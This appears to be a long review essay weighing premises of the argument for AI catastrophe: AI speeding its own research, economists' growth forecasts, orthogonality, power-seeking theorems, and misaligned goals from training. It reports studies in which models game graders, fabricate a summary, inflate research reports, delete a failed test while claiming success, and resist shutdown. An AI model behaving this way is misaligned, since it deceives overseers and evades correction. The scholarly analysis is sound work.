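The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation for the acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to have caused the change. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, perhaps because the same method reached Anthropic later. If so, much of the acceleration is a one-time gain, not the start of a loop in which AI speeds up its own development. METR partly agrees, since it thinks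 factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. They disagree mainly about what has driven progress since then.

OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss have a similar problem. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist published the figures for models going back to 2022 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka welcomed the data as rare confirmation from inside a company that pretraining still brings gains.

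But a sudden drop in loss is not enough to show what caused it. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. The measurements also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into units. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures are good evidence that progress has not stalled, but they only weakly support the claim that AI caused that progress.

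### Whether AI can do the inventive part of research

The feedback loop also depends on which parts of research AI can do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to choose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI systems developed training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and giving the AI systems human ideas to start from did not help.

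In Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and these models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that made their work sound more original and successful than it was. Newer models that probably knew the published method did better but still did not match it.

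These results are compatible. Chen and colleagues gave their AI researchers public benchmarks to improve on, and *TasteVal* also set the tasks in advance. Epoch's task had a score too, but reaching it required a new idea. Epoch tested only one invention, and its main results come from models that were no longer the newest at publication, so the failure may not last. It still means that AI could do a quarter of the research without doing a quarter of the part that matters most. If progress is limited by new ideas, a large increase in experimental work might raise the effective value of E only a little.

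In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that the evidence that AI will soon automate AI research became much stronger in 2026, while the evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow became only moderately stronger. People often conflate these two conclusions. Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The figures from Anthropic mostly concern research labor. They are weaker evidence about whether effort will keep rising if companies run short of computing power for experiments, and Davidson considers an explosion "far from inevitable". Cotra is more alarmed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), writing that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

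### What economists say about bottlenecks

Economists have studied for a long time what happens when a technology speeds up part of a process. A standard formula gives the overall speed-up:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original work that the technology helps with, and s is how many times faster it makes that share. If AI can speed up half of research work, research as a whole can become at most twice as fast, even if AI does its half instantly. If AI can speed up 90% of the work, the limit is ten times as fast.

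Davidson argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse. The formula shows only that AI must be able to help with at least about 41% of the work to produce a speed-up of 1.7, which is compatible with a permanent limit of 2. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is better evidence against such a low limit, though most of the data behind it are secret.

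Delays in adopting a technology matter as much to the economy as limits on what the technology can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganized the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous and organizations must learn from experience. They do not deny that AI could eventually transform the economy, as electricity did.

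This view is mainly about how quickly a new capability changes the world outside the laboratory, so results in mathematics don't refute it. It is weakest when applied to AI companies, which adopt their own tools almost immediately. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Slow diffusion could therefore leave most industries much as they are while AI research speeds up. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to the catastrophe argument depends heavily on whether people would still control the systems that such research produced. Whether greater capability would give an AI control over the world is a separate question, which falls under the premise about correction.

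Some economic models produce explosive growth. Ordinarily, a country that keeps adding machines runs short of people to work with them, so each new machine adds less output than the last. If AI can replace workers, the country can build more AI as well, and use some of the extra output to build still more. If AI also makes discoveries, growth can accelerate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reviews this literature and cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly substitute for human labor. In a model by Anton Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year, fast enough to double in just over four years. By contrast, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term.

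Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu estimated the effect of the tasks that AI could profitably take over soon, while the models of explosive growth assume AI that can do nearly everything. Economists might therefore agree on how a given level of AI would affect growth and differ only on how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking people to forecast growth while assuming the same level of AI.

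### The economists' forecasts

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents, who took eight hours on average, forecast annual growth in US output given everything they believed, then forecast it again for a rapid scenario. In that scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers can do years of work in months or days. US output was growing about 2.4% a year when they answered.

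| Median forecast of annual growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, the economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, including 14% for the rapid scenario. Even in the moderate scenario, AI can complete almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days. But the median economist thought that two decades after AI had surpassed people at most tasks, the economy would be growing only one percentage point faster than otherwise. That is far from explosive growth, though it is still a large gain and would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050, according to the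 Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

In their written reasons, economists mentioned the decades of delay between earlier inventions and their benefits, work that still needs people, shortages of power and chips, and an aging population. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, since none ever has. They were also unsure of their forecasts, and for the late 2040s under rapid progress, the median economist's range ran from 1% to 7% growth, with a 10% chance of something higher. A few respondents pointed out that extinction or social collapse would also reduce growth, so a low forecast does not always mean the forecaster expects AI to have little effect.

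Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes was over the economic effects of very capable AI, not how soon it will arrive. So the dispute about explosive growth would probably continue even if everyone agreed about the technology. The study also found that differences within each group were larger than differences between groups.

Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had recruited for being well known. Coefficient Giving, the alignment community's largest funder, paid for the study, although the economists' answers give little support to that community's more dramatic expectations. The survey closed before most of the 2026 evidence about AI-led research appeared.

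### How each field regards the three claims

| Claim | Machine learning | Economics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will surpass experts at most intellectual work | Close to broadly accepted after the results of 2026, though AI remains weaker where nobody can easily check its work | Widely taken seriously; the average economist expects substantial progress by 2030 | Rarely the main point of dispute; Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about what follows |
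| This will happen within decades | Widely held, but dates vary greatly with the definition and wording | The average economist gives 14% to the rapid scenario by 2030; many others expect it later or not at all | No special expertise |
| AI will then sharply speed up its own development | Contested; AI already helps, but researchers dispute how much and whether the gains will compound | Possible in some models; most economists surveyed do not expect explosive growth in the economy | Contested, mainly over whether returns to research stay high enough |

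Confidence that AI research will feed on itself and produce superintelligence within a year or two is still mostly limited to the alignment community and some people at AI companies. The economists' forecasts are weaker evidence against this view than they seem, because they cover total output, including haircuts, houses and hospital care. AI software could improve a thousandfold before it had much effect on any of these.

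## The premise that advanced AI will have its own goals and seek power

An AI system could outperform every human researcher and never try to take power. The usual argument that it would try has three premises: advanced AI systems will be agents that pursue goals, high intelligence can go with almost any goal (orthogonality), and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power (instrumental convergence). Hardly anyone disputes a weak version of each premise, but the argument for catastrophe needs stronger versions.

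### AI agents and utility maximizers

AI agents, in the everyday sense, are already common commercial products. A user describes an objective, a language model plans how to achieve it, and software carries out the plan and returns the results so the model can adjust. Claude worked roughly this way when it rewrote half a million lines of code. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) thinks it is debatable whether highly capable AI has to be an agent, but expects people to build agents anyway, because a system that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace human labor.

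Philosophers disagree about whether such systems have goals in any deeper sense. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite Cappelen and Dever's argument that language models are already full agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Heylighen (2026) argues the opposite in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Living things must maintain themselves or die, and evolution gave them drives that help them do so. A language model has no such needs and takes its goals from the user's prompt, so Heylighen thinks it has no motive to protect itself or dominate anyone.

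The origin of an AI's goals may matter less than Heylighen suggests. An agent working on a user's task has an instrumental reason to keep running even if it has no survival instinct. But if Heylighen is right, that reason should disappear once the task is done.

A much stronger claim is that any sufficiently capable agent will behave as if it were maximizing a single utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The expected utility of an action A is:

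EU(A) = Σ P(W | A) × U(W)

Here U(W) is the utility of outcome W, P(W | A) is the probability of W if the agent does A, and Σ sums over all outcomes. An action with an equal chance of yielding a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent would choose it over a certain utility of 4. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that AI researchers have traditionally assumed this theory as their model of a rational machine, although it describes how people should decide rather than how they do.

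The stronger claim matters because maximizing can be open-ended. A commercial agent's job is finished once it has booked a flight, but an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips in the world can always do better by making more, and would give up anything else to make one more.

### The coherence argument

The main argument that capable agents will be maximizers is that others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. It starts with a cherry and pays $1 to swap it for a banana, $1 to swap the banana for an apple, and $1 to swap the apple for a cherry. It now has a cherry again and $3 less, and a trader could repeat this until the agent ran out of money.

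Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences follow certain rules will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility. One rule forbids circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Another requires the agent to be able to compare any two options. According to Tarsney, Yudkowsky argues that agents who don't maximize expected utility are vulnerable to sure losses, and that any optimization process, such as training, will penalize those losses and so eliminate them.

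Tarsney is skeptical and cites critiques by fellow philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. Thorstad (2026) also notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that it may not be obvious that AI agents will maximize expected utility.

The rule that an agent must be able to compare any two options is particularly hard to defend by arguing that breaking it leads to sure losses. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still has none if the Paris job pays $1,000 more. It prefers the better-paid Paris job to the ordinary one. No utility function fits these preferences, because Rome would need the same utility as both Paris jobs. The agent might swap the better-paid Paris job for Rome and then swap Rome for the ordinary Paris job, losing $1,000. But it can prevent this by remembering which options it has given up and never accepting anything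 worse than one of them.

Such an agent avoids sure losses without maximizing a utility function. But it has to take its past choices into account, which an expected utility maximizer never does, and decision theorists disagree about whether that is rational. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a view called resolute choice, which says an agent should pick the best plan at the start and stick to it even if a different action looks better later. Gallow notes that this is not the orthodox view.

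Training also corrects inconsistent preferences only when they cause actual losses. If nobody offers an agent the series of trades that would exploit them, training may leave them unchanged.

Even consistent preferences reveal little about what an agent wants. The agent in the fruit example might have paid $3 for three trades because it enjoys trading. If utility can depend on the agent's own actions, almost any behavior, including never taking power from anyone, maximizes some utility function. An argument from consistency to a paperclip maximizer would also need the premise that capable agents care only about results, not how they achieve them.

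Thorstad observes that many arguments that AI will pursue power assume it will do something close to maximizing expected utility, and those arguments are weaker without that assumption. An AI that doesn't maximize expected utility could still be dangerous, since people don't maximize it either and some of them have seized control of countries.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis is only about which goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the thesis and then argue as if they had shown that hostile goals are likely.

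Yudkowsky and Soares separate their claim about the nature of intelligence from their claim about training. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that current methods can in practice produce an enormous variety of goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. Arguments about the nature of intelligence cannot establish this second claim.

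The philosophers Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument for existential risk as combining orthogonality with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both premises but think the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, at a level far beyond theirs in virtually every domain. Orthogonality concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end.

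Müller and Cannon then try using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. People can reflect on their goals, sometimes for ethical reasons, and change them. A system with far more general intelligence should be able to do this too, so it is doubtful that it could have just any goal. Using instrumental intelligence in both premises also raises a problem. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. To be dangerous, it must think beyond the board and realize, for example, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. But if it can think of these things, they see no reason why it could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

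The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that an AI could consider changing its goal but would have no reason to do it. Suppose an AI whose goal is to maximize paperclips considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It can judge the switch only by the number of paperclips that would result. Switching would usually lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. He adds that all of this reasoning is instrumental, and that he would struggle to name any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

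There are exceptions, but they are exotic. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and reads its code. The captor will maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer changes its goal to preserving ecosystems, and will otherwise destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it comes across. The maximizer changes its goal because that leads to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, concludes that some environments rule out particular combinations of intelligence and goals, although other environments might allow them.

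Häggström also concedes that his reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them is enough to make an agent act on them. Even then, people might not be safe, because if the true morality required maximizing pleasure, for instance, a superintelligent AI might have a moral reason to replace people with something that feels more of it.

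Häggström's reply shows that the argument can use a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout. But it relies on an agent with one fixed goal, which is close to the claim about utility maximizers that the coherence argument fails to establish. People have many goals and can use some of them to criticize others, and an AI trained on human writing might do the same, whether or not there are objective moral truths. Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. This is a reason to expect some goals more than others in language models, but it doesn't show that other combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. A model can also learn what people value without acting on it.

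### A choice between four outcomes

A small example shows why agents with very different goals might behave alike. Suppose an agent must end up in one of four states. It can go directly to A, or it can go to a hub and from there to B, C or D. We don't know what the agent wants, so we assign each state an independent random value between 0 and 1. Each state is equally likely to have the highest value, so an agent that heads for the best state will go through the hub three times in four, even though the hub itself has no value. If A represents shutdown, three out of four random goals give the agent a reason to avoid it, and with 99 states beyond the hub, 99 out of 100 would.

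The example assumes that going through the hub is free. If it costs c, where c is between 0 and 1, then the chance that an agent chooses the hub is:

3/4 − c + c⁴/4

The chance falls to about 50% if the cost is 0.25 and to about 27% if it is 0.5. More options are still useful to most agents, but many would not accept that cost.

The result also depends on treating B, C and D as separate outcomes with independent values. If the agent values all three equally, it effectively has only two options, and the chance of choosing the hub is 50% even when choosing it carries no penalty.

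### What the power-seeking theorems add

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They were responding partly to LeCun and other skeptics, who suspect that people worry about power-seeking AI because they imagine it has human instincts. In the theorems, the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the agent's environment, not from such instincts.

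Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning. It consists of a set of states and actions that move an agent between them, and a reward function gives the agent a certain reward in each state. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many reward functions:

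POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the starting state s. V(s) is the most total reward the agent can collect starting from s, with later rewards counting for less. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two other states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

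Turner and colleagues don't need the hub example's assumption that the values of the four states are independent of each other. They take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose one action gives the agent a copy of all the options that a second action would, and possibly more. Then, under certain conditions, at least as many of the rearranged reward functions favor the first action as favor the second. In this sense, "most" reward functions favor keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown.

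*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthened the result. In a small environment with one shutdown state and three other states where the agent could stay, it raised the minimum share of rearranged reward functions that favor avoiding shutdown from half to three-quarters. The paper also suggests that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

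None of this proves that AI will take power from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Tarsney adds that the theorems assume the agent's goal is a discounted sum of rewards over time and make substantial assumptions about its situation. The theorems also apply to optimal policies, and trained systems are not optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies, but its results still describe what happens for most of the goals that training could target, not for the goals that developers choose.

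### From random goals to trained ones

Developers do not pick goals at random. Thorstad gives the example of a person who could either help an old lady cross the street, which the person values at 1, or rob her, which the person values at −100. Swapping these numbers produces someone who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favor a crime, without making the person any more dangerous. Similarly, the arrangements in which an AI accepts shutdown are rare, but developers who train an AI to accept it are deliberately looking for one of them.

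A defender of the theorems can reply that developers might fail, and that nobody knows exactly which goals a trained system has. Tarsney uses random goals as one way to represent that ignorance, but says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. Developers do have some evidence about those goals, since they choose the training data and can watch how a system behaves. How much they can conclude from its behavior depends on how reliably training works.

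Thorstad also objects that the theorems depend on how many states shutdown consists of. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there. In the hub example, replacing A with 100 different versions of A would reduce the share of agents that go through the hub from 75% to about 3%.

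Defenders could accept that agents would go to Dreamland, but then developers would have an easy way to make AI safe. They could say, more plausibly, that an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, but then counting states is a poor way to predict what the agent will do. The objection does not affect a simpler argument. An agent whose goal is to finish a task cannot do so in Dreamland or after shutdown. The argument that an agent would avoid shutdown is therefore stronger when it starts from a particular goal than when it starts from a count of all possible goals.

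### Useful, worth pursuing, and worth a catastrophe

Even if power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, the agent might not try to get it. Gallow made this distinction in 2024, noting that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the delivery.

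Gallow granted for the sake of argument that a superintelligent AI's desires are random, and asked what it would be likely to do. In a single decision between two options, it is as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the options are. Gallow found only three biases: the AI is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep its current desires, and to make choices that lead to more choices later.

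The preference for more choices is the same one as in the hub example. Gallow describes a game in which an agent is offered a different prize every day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, the first has only a one in ten chance of being the agent's favorite, so an agent with random desires will very probably wait.

But an agent that favors having more choices may still risk its survival. In another of Gallow's games, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires will often play. This odd result depends on the agent caring separately about every way the game could end, including which round it dies in. Real agents probably don't have such desires, but they don't have random desires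 either.

Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support its alarming conclusions.

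Thorstad also argues that AI would cause a catastrophe in this way only if it pursued power so far that humanity permanently lost control. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and very few try to rule the world. Expecting to fail is only part of the reason, since most people also care about others and don't find world domination attractive. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without wanting to destroy all their rivals because they also care at least a little about the welfare of foreigners.

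A misaligned AI might lack such restraint, but Thorstad argues that misalignment alone doesn't guarantee that it would. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the AI places far too little value on people keeping control, or values something else enough to outweigh it.

Thorstad doubts that developers will build such systems, partly because language models already understand morality well. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because the answer shows that the model could identify what people would find acceptable, but doesn't show what it would do if it had the power to act.

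### When power is worth having

Tarsney's 2025 paper is partly a reply to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper. Tarsney agrees that nobody had given a satisfactory general argument for instrumental convergence, but he thinks there is something right about the idea and tries to prove it.

Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of results, or of probabilities of results. He proves that if one position gives an expected utility maximizer with random goals all the options of another, plus more, the agent is more likely to choose the position with more options. If that position expands its options in every direction, as a large amount of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. With some idealization, this also applies to survival and gathering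 information, because an agent that survives can usually still choose to do nothing, and one that gains information can still ignore it.

Real choices rarely work like this, because gaining some options usually means losing others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and then gets one of the other three at random. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. Which position is better depends on the kind of goals it has:

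| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing is better for an expected utility maximizer, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts much more about AI systems that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Most of them would find it tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or seeking it had very serious drawbacks. Instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world with many powerful rivals, where even the strongest has no real chance of near-absolute power.

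The premise about power-seeking therefore depends on the other premises. Tarsney's argument is strongest if one system has a decisive lead, as in Bostrom's version of the argument for catastrophic risk. Carlsmith's version doesn't assume such a lead, so it needs other reasons to expect AI to seek power, such as evidence about the goals that training produces.

An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, which again depends on what the AI wants.

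Tarsney's and Thorstad's positions are closer than they appear. Thorstad accepts that it wouldn't be surprising if AI sought to put itself in a better position to achieve its goals. Tarsney doesn't defend the orthogonality thesis or claim that alignment is hard, and he isn't sure how much weight to give the overall argument for catastrophe. But he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". Thorstad doesn't discuss this defense in his 2026 paper.

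### Where the claims stand in philosophy and machine learning

Nearly everyone in machine learning would accept that companies are building AI agents that pursue goals over long tasks. The idea that an ideal agent maximizes expected utility is also standard in the field. But the further claim that any sufficiently capable system will become such a maximizer is held almost only within the AI safety community. Yudkowsky is its best-known defender, and the philosophers who have most closely examined the coherence argument for it tend to reject that argument.

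The orthogonality thesis has wide support as a claim about what is possible. Even Müller and Cannon accept it for instrumental intelligence, and *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of technical research, calls it and instrumental convergence "pivotal concepts". Philosophers who think that any intelligent agent can gain moral knowledge, and that this knowledge always motivates it, have a principled reason to disagree. People disagree about whether bad goals are likely, and philosophers have no special expertise in how training works.

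Beyond the claim that power is useful, instrumental convergence is contested in both AI research and philosophy. The theorem by Turner and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, yet most of the experts in Field's survey barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", and AI researchers surveyed in 2023 tended to doubt that leading systems would seek power by 2043. Philosophers now discuss the idea seriously in academic journals, but those who do come from a fairly small circle. Gallow and Tarsney both thank Simon Goldstein, Nate Sharadin and Elliott Thornley for their comments, and Tarsney also thanks Thorstad. They disagree enough to show that the circle doesn't enforce a common view, but their papers are a poor guide to what philosophers in general think.

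Unlike theorems about random goals, experiments can show how trained models behave. In some tests, language models have avoided shutdown or misled the people supervising them, so a model doesn't have to be a perfect utility maximizer to behave this way. But such tests are often artificial, and a model that occasionally resists shutdown to finish a task is very different from one that would disempower humanity to do so.

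## The premise that training will not reliably produce the intended goals

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some outputs more than others, rather than by specifying a goal directly. Training strengthens whatever tendencies earned the reward, and these sometimes differ from what the developers intended. Machine-learning researchers have named two ways this can happen.

Specification gaming means doing well on a stated measure without doing what people intended, as the boat did when it circled for points. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models in eight settings with loopholes. In one setting, a batch of small data-entry jobs included summarizing an article whose file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the scoring program, which checked little more than the format of the answers,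 and then made up a summary of the missing article. Every leading model in the study exploited loopholes at least occasionally in most of the settings.

The study also compared four models before and after developers used reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. The later versions gamed their tasks between 32% and 170% more often. Part of the increase is probably due to greater skill, since some of the earlier versions could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

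Two of the study's three authors were at MATS, the alignment training program, but this finding does not depend on the alignment community. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers must design training tasks to prevent "reward hacking", a common name for the same problem. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Similar behaviour also occurs in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set of tests.

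In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that coincides with the intended one during training, then competently pursues it in situations where the two differ. This can happen even when the measure is exactly right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skillfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

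In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although most of the keys were now useless. They had come to pursue keys for their own sake, which suggests how training might make a system gather resources without anyone rewarding it for that.

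In CoinRun, the problem was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. But the researchers knew which coincidence to remove, while developers who train a model on much of the internet and thousands of tasks don't know all the coincidences in their data.

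### From video games to the alignment problem

Early arguments about misalignment mostly used abstract concepts, and it was unclear whether they applied to systems trained with modern methods. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, restated them in terms that machine-learning researchers already used. They assume that developers train a very capable system to predict text and other data, then reward it according to human feedback. They expect three problems:

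- The system will exploit mistakes in the feedback, and do so more selectively as it learns what its supervisors can check.
- It will learn misaligned goals that carry over to new situations.
- It will seek power in order to achieve those goals.

The argument about goals relies on the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, training favors goals that consistently correlate with reward. Ngo and colleagues give three reasons why an unintended goal might correlate with reward. First, supervisors may consistently reward the wrong behavior. In one early experiment, people tried to train a simulated claw to grab a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grabbing. Second, a system might learn to pursue the feedback itself, such as the number that records its score. Third, the correlation may be a coincidence, as it was with reaching the end of the level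 in CoinRun.

A common objection is that a highly capable system would understand what its developers intended. Ngo and colleagues answer that a system can understand an intention without adopting it, because it does not choose its own goals. Training adjusts it toward whatever earns reward.

They accept that a system could learn several goals at once, and that good ones might restrain bad ones, but they worry about loopholes. Suppose a system aims both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, and its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. If it can think of enough ways to make money, some will probably count as honest by its standard but dishonest by ours.

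Ngo and colleagues conclude that very capable systems "could" learn goals that conflict with human interests unless people make a substantial effort to prevent it. This claim goes well beyond the weak form of the premise because it concerns systems far more capable than a CoinRun agent. But someone could accept the argument and still expect that effort to succeed.

### The strong form and the evolution analogy

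Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a much stronger premise, that the goals of a very capable system would almost certainly be incompatible with human survival. The experiments with video games don't show this, since an agent can learn an unintended goal without becoming dangerous. The stronger premise rests mainly on an analogy with human evolution and an argument about the number of possible goals.

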